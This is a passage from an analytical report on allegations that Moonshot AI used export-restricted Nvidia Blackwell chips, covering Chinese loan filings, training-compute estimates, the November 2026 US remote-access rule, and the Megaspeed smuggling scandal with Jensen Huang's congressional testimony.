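The documents concern a loan to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to buy the servers, Stan reported. As security, it gave the bank the servers and its 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) contract to rent them to Moonshot. Lingmeixin and the bank signed two contracts on 4 August, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). Its account of the Bloomberg report describes the documents as filings to regulators in Beijing.

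Lingmeixin's supplier mainly sold Maotai and other alcohol, and had only recently moved into AI. The documents don't show where the supplier got the servers. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence. BIS refused licences for B300s by default, so one would be very surprising.

Loan papers have an advantage over an anonymous tip because the people who wrote them were trying to arrange a loan, not to embarrass Moonshot or please the White House. A bank lending against a rental contract also has good reason to check that the contract exists.

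But the borrower had a motive to exaggerate, because a drone distributor asking for $30 million would look much safer to lend to if one of China's best-known AI companies were its tenant, paying rent worth more than twice the loan. The two contracts signed on 4 August were between Lingmeixin and the bank, so they would not have needed Moonshot's signature. Moonshot said that the documents were inaccurate, that it had no business relationship with Lingmeixin, and that it had not taken part in or approved the financing.

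That denial is much more specific than anything the company is known to have said in July. It would still be true if Moonshot had used the servers through an intermediary that rented them from Lingmeixin. After Bloomberg asked for comment on 3 November, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records in the official database. The removal isn't evidence for or against a real deal, because a lender correcting a false entry and a company hiding a real deal would both have removed the name.

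The rent was also oddly high, at about $2 million a server, or roughly 350% above the going US rate by Bloomberg's estimate. Smuggled goods would be expected to carry a large premium, but it is not obvious why Moonshot would pay it in China when, in August, it could generally rent Blackwells abroad without breaking a US rule. It may have been desperate, since it had stopped taking new subscribers the month before, or it may have needed to keep some customers' data in China. A dishonest borrower would also have had a reason to inflate the rent.

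Supermicro, which built the servers, said it did no business with the companies involved and followed US export rules. Like Nvidia's reply, this doesn't rule out the servers being in Qingyang, because the drinks company could have bought them from an earlier buyer. Stan also cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that smugglers had already brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China. If that is even roughly right, finding 256 of them in one city would not be surprising.

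### Could 32 servers have trained K3?

If the August date is right, Moonshot did not use these servers to train the K3 it released in July. The number of servers is also a clue to what Moonshot could have wanted them for.

Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the active parameters by the training tokens and by six. The six is there because, for each token, every active parameter takes about two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which examined K3's released configuration, also gives Moonshot's figure of 104 billion active parameters.

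The abstract of Moonshot AI's K3 report doesn't give the number of training tokens, so the estimates below use an assumed range. The low figure is 15.5 trillion, which *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports for K3's predecessor. The high figure is about 50 trillion, which K3 would have needed if Moonshot increased the training tokens in proportion to the active parameters, of which K2 had 32 billion.

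Each server holds eight chips, so 32 servers hold 256. A realistic speed for a B300 in a large training run is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a little under half its theoretical peak on 16-bit numbers. Together the chips would do about 2.2 × 10²² operations a day. With 15.5 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

- 6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations
- 9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2.2 × 10²² per day = about 440 days

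| Assumed training tokens | Operations | Time on 256 B300s | B300s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 years | About 1,240 |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 years | About 2,400 |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years | About 4,000 |

Even with the low figure, a run that began on 4 August 2026 would finish in October 2027. If Moonshot doubled the speed by training with 8-bit numbers, the run would still take about seven months. These estimates exclude failed runs, experiments and the later stages of training, so the actual time would be longer.

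The low figure is about 112,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. It almost exactly matches the earlier estimate of 1,600 chips for 70 days, which came from the hardware budget in the *A.X K2 Technical Report*. The match is partly luck, but it suggests that the assumed speed is reasonable.

So the documents, even if accurate, don't show that Moonshot had enough Blackwells in Qingyang to train a model like K3, let alone a larger K4. The servers could have been part of a bigger cluster, as in The Information's account of K3's training. On their own, they could still train a model of K2's size in about four and a half months.

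Lingmeixin's 32 B300 servers would be well suited to running K3 for customers. The model's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, and a B300 server has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory on its chips. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) found in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, a technical analysis for SemiAnalysis, that K3 runs well on a single B300 server but does not fit on a single B200 server. Each of Lingmeixin's servers could therefore hold its own copy of the model.

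That would not serve many people. Chen and colleagues tested K3 on recordings of real programming work, in which the model typically had to read about 142,000 tokens each turn. On one B300 server, throughput stopped rising once more than about eight sessions ran at once, because the chips ran out of memory for text they had already processed. At that rate, 32 servers would handle around 250 heavy programming sessions at once. Short chats need far less memory, so the servers could handle many more of them.

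By the same arithmetic, K3's size doesn't show which chips Moonshot used. InfoQ reported that Moonshot trained K2 on H800s. If an H800 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 3,100 of them could have trained K3 in 90 days at the low end of the range, and about 10,000 at the high end. A well-funded Chinese company might have obtained that many older chips. Nothing about the finished model required Blackwells, so the case that Moonshot used them depends on what people say they know.

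### Looking for chips in Europe and Indonesia

In early November CNBC reported that Moonshot had tried to rent Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe. Moonshot wanted at least 8,000, according to *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026). Hess wrote on 6 November that the company was approaching "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

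By the estimates above, 8,000 Blackwells could repeat K3's main training run in two to seven weeks. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot wanted them mostly for running models, though it also asked about clusters for training. The focus on running models fits the company's known shortage of chips to serve its popular model.

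The inquiry shows that Moonshot wanted chips, but it doesn't establish what chips the company already had. It is evidence against the idea that Moonshot had so many smuggled Blackwells that it didn't need to look elsewhere. It also shows that Moonshot tried to get American chips by a route that US law then left open. But a company can use lawful and unlawful routes at the same time, so the inquiry doesn't refute the claims about chips in China.

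In the week of 16 November, The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot had dropped an agreement to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, after the United States announced a rule against such arrangements.

How many chips $150 million would have rented depends on the length of the deal, which is not known. If the data centre charged American prices and the term matched the one in Qingyang, the money would have rented about 330 eight-chip servers, ten times as many as Lingmeixin had. Either assumption could be wrong, but the comparison shows how much cheaper renting abroad would be than paying the premium in China.

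The cancelled deal is the best evidence in these reports that Moonshot made, or planned to make, serious use of data centres in South-East Asia. It makes Kratsios's claim about Thailand more plausible, because a company that agreed a large deal in Indonesia might well have made an earlier one nearby. It doesn't confirm the claim, because the deal was in a different country and Moonshot gave it up in November, four months after Kratsios wrote that the company had already used chips in Thailand.

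### The November rule on remote access

The rule that ended the Indonesian deal closed most of the gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't buy. BIS (2026) released it on 15 November as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comments on it. It came into force on 19 November.

The bureau announced that the rule had been written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened Moonshot with sanctions in July, though the rule applies to Chinese companies generally.

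Under the rule, suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent. This applies anywhere in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau.

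"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to compare chips. A B300 scores over 50,000, so fewer than 240 of them reach the limit, or about three or four GB300 racks or 30 eight-chip servers. For the older H200, the limit is about 760 chips. The 8,000 Blackwells that Moonshot wanted in Europe would be more than 30 times the limit, and a supplier who knew about such a deal would now need a licence.

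BIS adds together data centres that are linked to share work. Moonshot reportedly split K3's training across several small sites in China, but splitting a training run that way would not avoid the limit, because the sites would have to be linked. To run the finished model, a company could rent a few dozen servers from each of several unconnected data centres, since K3 fits on one B300 server. The rule therefore probably restricts training more tightly than it restricts serving customers.

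The rule also applies when a data centre changes its business. If a Thai company buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese one above the limit, it may need a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already providing that much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions", which matters to any business that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

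A separate part of the rule restricts sales by country. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that exporters would need licences for five more countries, which Morrison Foerster lists as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to qualifying American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports them. For other buyers in Thailand, a supplier now needs a licence to deliver a GB300 rack even if no Chinese company will use it.

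In early December the rule was in force, but parts of it could still change. BIS was accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the deadline for existing data centres had not passed. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies consider commenting on the 12-million-point limit and on the way BIS adds up linked sites.

### Which of Kratsios's claims the evidence supports

Later reporting best supports his most cautious claim, that Moonshot had "likely" used Blackwells to train its models. The Information's three sources went further by naming K3. OODA Loop fairly described their account as confirming part of his statement. The evidence is still testimony from unnamed people, and Moonshot has not published a description of its training hardware that would settle the matter.

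Later reporting gives less support to his claim that Moonshot had "acquired" GB300 servers. In both later accounts of Moonshot using Blackwells inside China, somebody else had the machines. The Information described chips in two other companies' data centres, and Lingmeixin owned the ones in Qingyang. Neither account describes GB300s, which Nvidia sells mostly in racks of 72 chips. The servers in both accounts had eight chips each.

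Kratsios may have known about other machines that no journalist has found, or he may have used his words loosely. A B300 server contains the same type of AI chip as a GB300 rack, and an official working from a summary could easily confuse the two. He might also have used "acquired" to describe a long rental. If he used both terms loosely, he was wrong about the product and the ownership but right that Moonshot had the use of restricted chips.

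Ownership also matters less inside China than in Thailand, because a Blackwell server needed a US licence to enter China no matter who owned it. If The Information's sources were right and nobody had a licence, somebody broke the export rules before Moonshot's engineers logged in. Moonshot's responsibility would then depend on whether it knew about the violation.

The B300 documents don't supply the evidence missing from his claim about GB300s. They concern a different product in a different country from the one he named, and the contract dates from August, after he made the accusation. If the rental was real, the documents at most make it more believable that Moonshot would use restricted chips in China when it could get them.

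The claim about Thailand remains unconfirmed. OODA Loop reported that Kratsios said Moonshot had trained K3 at a Thai data centre, but he had written only that Moonshot had accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its models. If The Information's sources were right, Moonshot trained K3 at least partly on other companies' chips, apparently in China. It could have used chips in Thailand for another part of the work, or for a different model.

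Even if he was right about Thailand, Moonshot may not have broken the law there, because the new licence requirement took effect four months after his post.

The government may take a stricter view of past arrangements. Morrison Foerster noted that the November rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. The firm advised data centre operators to assess their enforcement risk. A Thai company that rented GB300s to Moonshot in the spring of 2026 would have a reasonable defence but could not be certain that BIS would accept it.

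### The investigation

In the week of Kratsios's post, a BIS spokesperson told The Information that the bureau was formally investigating whether Chinese companies like Moonshot were gaining access to advanced American AI chips. This mattered more than a post on X because BIS can demand records from exporters and refer cases to prosecutors. But the spokesperson described an inquiry into Chinese companies in general, and the existence of an investigation does not establish that Moonshot obtained the chips. Talk of putting Moonshot on the Entity List was still preliminary.

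No US agency appears to have announced a finding or penalty against Moonshot over its chips by 6 December 2026. When Stan reported on the Qingyang documents in November, the White House's claim was still an accusation, and Moonshot planned to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027.

The lack of a result is weak evidence for either side. In the Supermicro case, about ten months passed between the alleged shipments of spring 2025 and the charges. BIS would also have to trace chips through companies in China that have no reason to cooperate. The Qingyang papers show how hard that could be, since the trail ran from a drone distributor to a drinks seller and ended there.

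## Megaspeed and Huang's testimony to Congress

In November 2026 a scandal broke over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out time on Nvidia chips. In early December Huang had to answer questions under oath from Congress about smuggling. The Megaspeed case is a good test of his assurances about smuggling, although it isn't about Moonshot. Megaspeed was a large customer, and Nvidia said it had checked the company's stock but still miscounted its chips by tens of thousands.

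### What Megaspeed bought

The New York Times reported that a Megaspeed affiliate had bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). Reuters later reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totalling about $13.3 billion. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this total isn't what Megaspeed spent, because it includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals. Reuters could not establish which deals went through or whether any needed an export licence. The records don't show hardware reaching China or name the people who used the computing power.

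They do name a customer, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, both as part of a deal to supply computing until March 2028. Both deposits work out at about $3.45 million a unit, a normal price for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

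If the units were racks, they held about 76,000 chips, and Apex was depositing roughly the full price of hardware that it would use but not own. BIS had left open whether chips rented in this way are "for" their owner or the customer. Alibaba has said that Apex never diverted chips in breach of US rules. That could be true even if Apex used all the chips, since they could have stayed in South-East Asia.

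### When did Nvidia stop selling to it?

Suspicion of Megaspeed became public in October 2025, when the New York Times reported that US officials were examining whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the controls. Commerce Department investigators had already requested Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed in May, according to a government timeline cited in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Huang said in Taipei that same month that there was no evidence of diversion. The request doesn't show that anyone broke the law, but it meant Nvidia knew the government was worried about Megaspeed.

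Nvidia says it acted quickly. A spokesperson told the Financial Times in November 2026 that the company had put Megaspeed on its block list in June 2025, "prohibiting any further sales or shipments". The spokesperson stressed that the block was voluntary. Megaspeed was not then on the Entity List, and BIS had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer.

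Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave a later date, telling House investigators on 2 December that he had directed the company to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a partial block in June that Teter extended in October. But if October is right, Nvidia did not stop sales until about five months after the request for records, around the time the story reached the newspapers. Teter told a White House official in about August 2026 that Nvidia had ended the business because of bad publicity around a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang.

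Neither date fits easily with Malaysian trade records, which show that Megaspeed later imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Bloomberg found the records, and *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares them with Nvidia's account. The shipment amounts to about 244 racks, eleven times the rough estimate of what Moonshot needed to train K3. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since the block, but a shipment of this size is very unlikely to have been spare parts.

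The Reuters records suggest an explanation. They include an $804 million order for GB300s from an American supplier with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist. They also include an agreement to add 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity by the end of February 2026. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a GB300 rack has a peak of about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, so the agreement required 249 racks:

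- 44,820 ÷ 180 = 249 racks, or 17,928 chips
- $787 million ÷ 17,544 = about $44,860 a chip in the Malaysian records
- 17,928 × $44,860 = about $804 million

The last figure is the value of the order. The numbers match closely, so the November imports were probably most of that order, shipped to fulfil the capacity agreement. In that case the supplier sold the racks to Megaspeed, and Nvidia may have been telling the truth about its own sales. The supplier could have taken the order before the block, or Nvidia might never have told it to stop. Teter said Nvidia had blocked other companies in Alice Huang's network since November 2026, but might not have told the server makers that distribute its products in South-East Asia.

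Nvidia's statements at the time are harder to explain. In mid-November 2025 the company told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, and that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and been told no. It said this even though it had already blocked Megaspeed. In December it said it had found the missing hardware after checking more warehouses, but did not say how many chips it had found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

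Bloomberg also found that Nvidia undercounted by 50,000 when it told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners. At the Malaysian price, 50,000 GB300s would be worth $2.2 billion, though older chips would be worth less. The error doesn't show that any chips went to China, but it would have limited the usefulness of an inventory check, because Nvidia wouldn't have noticed if chips it didn't know about were missing.

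In late October 2026, Huang still described Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed as routine, according to EconoTimes. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner on 10 November.

### The servers in China

On 1 December 2026, the day Huang testified to the House, the New York Times reported that it had traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to Chinese companies tied to Alice Huang and her family. Twenty-eight of the servers contained Blackwell chips. The newspaper could not establish when the servers had entered China.

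The date is crucial for most of the servers. A server with older chips might have arrived before the United States restricted those chips, or might contain a version that Nvidia designed for China. The date matters much less for the 28 Blackwell servers, because the controls already covered chips that powerful when Nvidia began selling Blackwells.

Three days earlier, *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) had reported on Blackwell racks in a Chinese data centre linked to a $14 million loan and to Alice Huang. The evidence included loan papers, as did the documents about Moonshot and the B300s in Qingyang.

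These reports are the best public evidence that restricted chips reached people connected with Megaspeed. They don't show that the chips ever belonged to Megaspeed, since the companies could have bought them from anyone on the black market. The amounts are also small compared with Megaspeed's purchases. At eight chips per server, 400 servers would hold about 3,200 chips, and the 28 with Blackwells would hold 224. By the earlier arithmetic, training a model like K3 on 224 Blackwells would take at least 16 months.

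### Alice Huang and the conflict of interest

Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, used to run Megaspeed. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believe she was recruited to gather information for China's Ministry of State Security. *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, noted that nobody has publicly proved the allegation. China has denied it, and prosecutors have not charged her with anything.

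Jensen Huang admitted in November that he had had an affair with her. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed she was a spy, had never received a government intelligence briefing about her, and had never given her confidential information. But he told House investigators that a computer and phone containing non-public Nvidia information had been in a Shanghai room she could enter while he slept or was out of the room. He believed this was in 2024. Prokerala's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026) quoted the exchange.

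The relationship would have been a problem for export compliance even if she had no link to Chinese intelligence. CBS News reported that, by Huang's account, it lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026. The Commerce Department asked for the Megaspeed records during that period, and both possible dates for the block and the Malaysian shipment also fall within it. While Nvidia had to decide how far to trust Megaspeed, Huang had an undisclosed private reason to think well of the person running it.

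In 2025 Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss the Singaporean government's investigation of her. Teter said he learned of the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to her and to a Megaspeed lawyer, and then to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about what he called a "strange issue". Kessler referred him to the bureau's enforcement officials, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation.

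A supplier has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a big customer is in trouble, and Teter got nothing from the officials. But when House investigators asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility". He also believed that Jensen Huang had withheld information from him.

Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation after Huang admitted the affair, and he resigned on 12 November. According to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026), Trump urged the company to take him back. Nvidia announced his return on 23 November, the same day the administration put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List.

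### What Huang conceded

On Tuesday 1 December, Huang spent more than 11 hours behind closed doors answering questions from the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House committee on competition with China. He began with a prepared defence, saying he believed that Nvidia had complied with all the relevant laws and that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge".

The two parties described the rest of the interview differently. Republicans published their account that evening in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, gave his in *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026). On Thursday Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee, and *Jensen Huang hearing*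 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quoted his answer to its chairman, Tim Scott.

| Occasion | Account | What Huang conceded |
|---|---|---|
| House, 1 December | Republican summary | He had seen reports that smuggling had occurred and "did not deny it" |
| House, 1 December | Meeks | He "now agrees that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China" |
| House, 1 December | Transcript, as quoted by Prokerala | "I see reports of it. And I'm not denying it" |
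| Senate, 3 December | Huang's own words | "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" |

Meeks's version is stronger than the transcript passage that Prokerala quoted, in which Huang didn't deny the claim but didn't agree that it was true. The text of the Republican summary is more exact, but according to its heading Huang "Finally Admits AI Chip Diversion Exists". Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, told reporters that Huang had "recanted". But according to the summary, Huang refused to say whether he stood by his earlier remarks and instead pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures.

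Huang had a lot to retract. Besides his statement in Taipei, he had publicly called diversion "fake news and Huawei propaganda", and Mast confronted him with those remarks.

On Thursday Huang removed most of the doubt by telling senators he believed smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgement of the smuggling. It was his first clear one, although he had implied as much in May, when he said he hoped Supermicro would avoid such problems in future.

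In the published excerpts, Huang conceded that smuggling was happening but didn't say how many chips were involved, which models they were or who had them. *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain with many tiers. CBS News reported that he also told senators he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers did not send chips to China.

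Huang's written position on Megaspeed shifted slightly, from a claim about what the company did to one only about what he had believed. On Tuesday he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips. In Thursday's written statement he said, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and added that recent reports had raised further questions. The New York Times had reported on the servers between the two statements, or at least too late for him to take the report into account in his House statement.

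### "Any customer it believed was diverting"

In both written statements, Huang said in almost the same words that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China.

This statement could be true even if every smuggling allegation against Nvidia's customers were true. It doesn't cover smugglers who buy from server makers, and it would still be true if Nvidia sold directly to a smuggler it believed was an honest customer.

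But a sincere belief doesn't excuse an exporter that ignores red flags. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had several warnings about Megaspeed, including the request for records and the two data centre operators who contradicted its account. Megaspeed also blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Korea Times. Whether Nvidia should have acted sooner depends on when it learned of each warning, and there is little public information about that.

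Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness", the legal term for deliberately avoiding knowledge. To support the charge, the Republican chairmen reported in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) that Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times in a 253-page transcript. That is about one such answer a page. Lawyers usually tell witnesses not to guess, and many of the questions were about Huang's private life, so the total is weak evidence for the charge.

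Some of Huang's answers are more troubling. He said he did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped the sales, although he had known for almost four weeks that the committees would be asking. He repeatedly said that Teter was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. But Teter thought Huang had kept information from him. Together, their accounts describe a system in which Huang left the checks to Teter without giving him all the facts.

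Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have suspected smuggling if up to 50 Blackwell chips, enough to fill six ordinary servers, could not be found. Equipment sometimes gets lost in large warehouses, and 50 chips are a tiny fraction of what Megaspeed bought. But a smuggler who knew about this tolerance could take a few servers from each of many sites.

### Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories

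In his written statement to the Senate, Huang mentioned neither Moonshot nor Kimi. He repeated his general position from July, calling open models "important to America's freedom to innovate" because researchers can examine and improve them.

In the House, investigators asked Huang whether Nvidia supported Chinese AI laboratories that were training models on Blackwells. He called the question hypothetical and said, "I have no direct knowledge." He then volunteered that Chinese firms could use American cloud companies in South-East Asia, and that those clouds contained Blackwells.

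That answer is consistent with Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand, and it makes such an arrangement sound ordinary. It doesn't confirm the claim, because Huang named no laboratory and was talking about American cloud companies, while Kratsios had not said who owned the machines in Thailand. It also provides no evidence about whether Moonshot acquired its own servers.

Huang told the House committees it would be good for America to sell Blackwells to China, according to the chairmen's guide to the transcript. He called Blackwell "a last-generation product now" and said the decision was up to the government. If Washington allowed the sales, a Chinese company could lawfully buy the kind of hardware that Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining.

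### Nvidia's new compliance measures

Huang told the Senate about several changes at Nvidia. The company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board had set up the committee on national security and export controls that it announced in November. The chief security officer would report directly to Huang. Nvidia had also deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

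The appointments should help with the failures inside Nvidia. A compliance chief with real independence might have asked why the block on Megaspeed didn't stop 244 racks, and a director could have asked Huang the same question. But neither can see a sale between two other companies unless Nvidia requires its partners to report it. An obvious reform would be to make every server maker check buyers against Nvidia's block list, but Huang did not mention such a requirement in his statement.

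Fleet Intelligence could be more useful for chips sold through intermediaries, because it concerns the hardware rather than the paperwork. Huang didn't explain how it works. Software can check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and mainland China is farther than that.

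Such a test is good at confirming that an honest customer's chips are where they should be, but much worse at finding stolen ones. A smuggler can disconnect the servers from the internet or avoid installing the software, and then Nvidia knows only that some chips aren't responding. That would still be a useful clue if Nvidia knew who had bought the chips and expected a response. But it might not know which chips to look for with a customer like Megaspeed, whose chip count it got wrong by 50,000.

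Even a perfect location check would not detect remote access. If a Chinese company rented a GB300 rack in Bangkok, the check would correctly show that the rack was in Bangkok. Nvidia or the government would need the cloud company's customer records to learn who was using it.

Teter's testimony also raises doubt about what Nvidia was trying to prevent. He told investigators that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, to handle H200 sales in China. Asked about reports that the firms might be fronts for smuggling, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, though the January rule required buyers to keep H200s away from military users there. Teter had also shown the government's draft security conditions for those sales to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly two other Chinese companies, collected their edits and presented their views to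 US officials at Kessler's request. Regulators often consult the businesses they regulate, but it is unusual for a seller to speak for foreign buyers about conditions meant to restrain them.

Huang told the Senate he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". His appeal for partnership with the government left open whether Nvidia, which had been arguing against compulsory tracking for more than a year, would now accept it.

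### Trump's support and the unfinished inquiries

Trump supported Huang throughout. According to Mollman and Feldman, Trump phoned him twice while Huang was out of the job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said Vance had called the board to urge Huang's return. Meeks said the White House had advised Huang on his testimony, reminding him to be "thoughtful", and had solicited a donation from Nvidia for its new ballroom. He noted that Nvidia gave the money shortly before Trump allowed H200 sales, though the timing doesn't show that the donation led to the decision.

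According to Meeks, Trump said a thorough investigation had cleared Huang. Huang testified that nobody from the administration had contacted him or his staff. Investigators could have relied on intelligence and Commerce Department files, but it is hard to call an investigation thorough if they never questioned the company.

A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing, but the Associated Press reported at about the same time that it was investigating Megaspeed. Both may be right, since investigators often open a case before they have evidence of a crime. At the hearing, Elizabeth Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the government had questioned him about smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall." He also said that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records.

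Huang told the House committees that he routinely deleted his text messages, so some evidence may already be gone. Meeks thought the deleted texts probably included messages to the president. Huang promised to keep his texts from then on. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve every document on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

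On 6 December several steps were still to come:

- Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The committee had authorised a subpoena in case he stayed away, though he said he would attend.
- Scott had asked Lutnick for the department's records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro, including a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.
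- Senators had raised the possibility of subpoenas for members of Nvidia's board.
- Huang had agreed to return to the House for more questions and to make other Nvidia employees available.
- Nvidia was continuing its own investigation of Megaspeed and said it had found no proof of smuggling.
- The Republican chairmen wanted Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

The letters may matter most to Nvidia's defence. Gioino observed that if Washington suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and never formally told Nvidia to stop supplying it, Huang's position is easier to defend and Lutnick's is harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting the company sooner.
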